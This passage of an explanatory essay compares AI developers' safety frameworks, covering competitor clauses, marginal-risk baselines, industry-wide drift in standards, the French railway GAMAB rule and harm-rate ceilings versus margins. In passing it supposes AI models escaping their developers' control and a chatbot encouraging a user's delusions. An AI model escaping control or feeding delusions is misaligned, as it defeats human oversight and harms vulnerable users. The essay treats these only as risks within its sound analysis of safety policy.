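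| Google DeepMind | Similarly capable public models with weaker security | It may lower its own recommended security |
| OpenAI | A rival's high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards |

OpenAI's clause has the clearest conditions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes the framework that contains this clause as still the foundation of the company's approach.

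The sixth developer, Anthropic, has since gone further. It originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other companies do.

#### The argument from added risk

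Anthropic argues in its defence that society's risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument is simpler for a single safeguard. If anyone can download an equally capable model that answers dangerous questions, a company that blocks the same questions takes on the burden of doing so but may prevent very little harm.

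Judging a model's risk against a baseline is sound in general. A chatbot that repeats a school chemistry textbook does not make anyone more dangerous, but without some baseline a developer would have to treat it as a threat. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends that safety frameworks concentrate on risks where a model does more than offer a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Williams and colleagues also accept marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, but object mainly to using competitors as the baseline.

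Their strongest objection is that the argument works for only some kinds of harm. For misuse, it assumes that attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by using both. An attacker might instead stay with the famous product, or use one model for a step that the other does badly. For accidents, the argument mostly fails. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, that user is no better off because a competitor's chatbot would have done the same, and every company that lowers its safeguards exposes more people. For loss of control, a second model adds risk. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

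A company also has to know that its rival's model is as capable and less protected. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and their published scores may come from different tests. Anthropic could not determine whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the relevant threshold when it activated stronger protections for that model.

Read literally, an added-risk rule can excuse every developer. If two companies release equally dangerous models, the threat could still occur if either model were absent, so neither would meet Meta's definition of critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine operator could argue that its own negligence made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

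#### How a whole industry can drift

Competitor clauses can lower standards suddenly. Suppose five companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a sixth releases a comparable model that blocks 60%. The five could each conclude that the harm is already done and reduce their safeguards. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, but it could keep that promise by blocking 61%, so the real protection is its separate condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully.

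Standards can also fall slowly, as they can with chained non-inferiority tests, except that each company's release can become part of every other company's baseline. *Marginal Risk is BS* points out that a developer can meet any limit on added risk by taking smaller steps more often, and that the number of developers multiplies the effect. If ten companies each add 1% to the total risk every month, the total grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. A limit on the yearly increase, shared by all developers, would prevent this, but companies would have to agree on how to divide it.

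A fixed baseline is easier to adopt. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts comparisons with a world before modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with comparisons that include the most dangerous models already available. The older baseline stays fixed, so comparing against it counts all the risk that AI has added since. Anthropic uses such a baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023, in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

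By contrast, xAI's December 2025 framework allowed its models to answer some otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find, including by internet search. An exception like this covers more requests as search engines and rival chatbots answer more questions.

Anthropic has added safeguards to its own use of the argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to proceed, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, management, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must all approve the decision.

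The policy also contains comparisons that can raise standards. If all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety, delaying its models if necessary. It makes a similar promise to delay if it has a clear lead. But if even one careless competitor is ahead or close behind, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The rule is therefore weakest when safety is most at risk, a consequence of the argument that no company can contain the risk alone.

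### The French railway principle

French railways have long used a relative rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"). As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Its reference is good current practice, whereas most competitor clauses use the least careful operator. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety because another airline had killed more passengers.

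"Globally" means that the rule applies to the system as a whole. A new signalling system could slightly raise the risk of one kind of accident if it reduced the risk of others by more. This is sensible when the same passengers face all the risks. It is less suitable for a chatbot, because its different harms often affect different people.

EU railway law uses both comparison and explicit limits. Under the common safety method in Regulation 402/2013, a company making a significant change can control a hazard by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. For explicit estimates, the rules include a target of no more than one failure per billion operating hours for technical failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident.

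The comparison route requires a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. A railway company therefore cannot justify a new system by comparing it with an old one that regulators would now reject. AI developers could copy this condition by checking the reference model against current absolute limits before using it, which would remove the problem of the unsafe reference.

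### Combining the rules

Drug regulators can face the same choice. Everson-Stewart and Emerson note that a drug can preserve the required share of its comparator's benefit and still fall below the smallest benefit that matters to patients. Suppose patients on a placebo die at 1.15 times the rate of those on the comparator, and a drug is worthwhile only if the placebo death rate is at least 1.10 times the drug's. If the relative test requires a new drug to preserve half the comparator's benefit on a log scale, a drug that just passes has a ratio of √1.15, or about 1.07, which is below the 1.10 minimum.

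For AI models, the rules differ most over a long series of releases. Suppose the original model has a true harm rate of 1%, and each release adds 0.25 percentage points, so the next five would have rates of 1.25%, 1.5%, 1.75%, 2% and 2.25%. If the developer knew these rates exactly and accepted a model exactly at a limit:

- a ceiling of 2% would stop the fifth release
- a margin of 0.5 points from the original would stop the third
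- a margin of 0.5 points from the latest version would stop none of them.

With real tests, the first two rules would usually block a release sooner, because the developer has to show that a candidate is below the limit. Suppose each test is large enough that a model as safe as the original would pass 90% of the time. The first release, at 1.25%, would then have roughly a 60% chance of passing the ceiling test and a one-in-three chance of passing the comparison with the original.

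The margin from the original model is the strictest rule here, but it has weaknesses in other situations. The table again assumes that the harm rates are known exactly.

| Original | Latest version | Candidate | 2% ceiling | 0.5 points from original | 0.5 points from latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.4% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
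| 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

In the second row, only the comparison with the latest version protects the improvement from 1.0% to 0.4%. In the third, only the ceiling shows that the whole series is too harmful. A developer who requires a candidate to pass all three rules catches both problems and still doesn't need to correct the error level, for the same reason as with many categories of harm. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the successor to an overcautious model fails unless the developer replaces the anchor.

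The rules also demand different knowledge:

| Rule | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Margin from the latest version | The difference between two current models, and good evidence that the latest one is safe |
| Margin from the original | The same difference for an older model, which must still run and still be a fair comparison |
| Ceiling on the harm rate | The candidate's true rate, including the grader's errors, and a rate that people can tolerate |
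| Limit on total harm | All of that, plus future use and the severity of failures |
| Comparison with competitors | Rivals' abilities and safeguards, and how users and attackers would respond to a change |

Developers can meet the first two requirements largely with their own models and tests. A ceiling requires more human grading and a decision that the developer should not make alone, but both are feasible for common harms such as bad medical advice. For rare catastrophes, no one can yet measure the rate that a ceiling would limit, so developers can instead combine capability thresholds with comparisons against a fixed early baseline. They should relax their safeguards against such catastrophes in response to a rival's weaker ones only when they can verify all the conditions in the last row.
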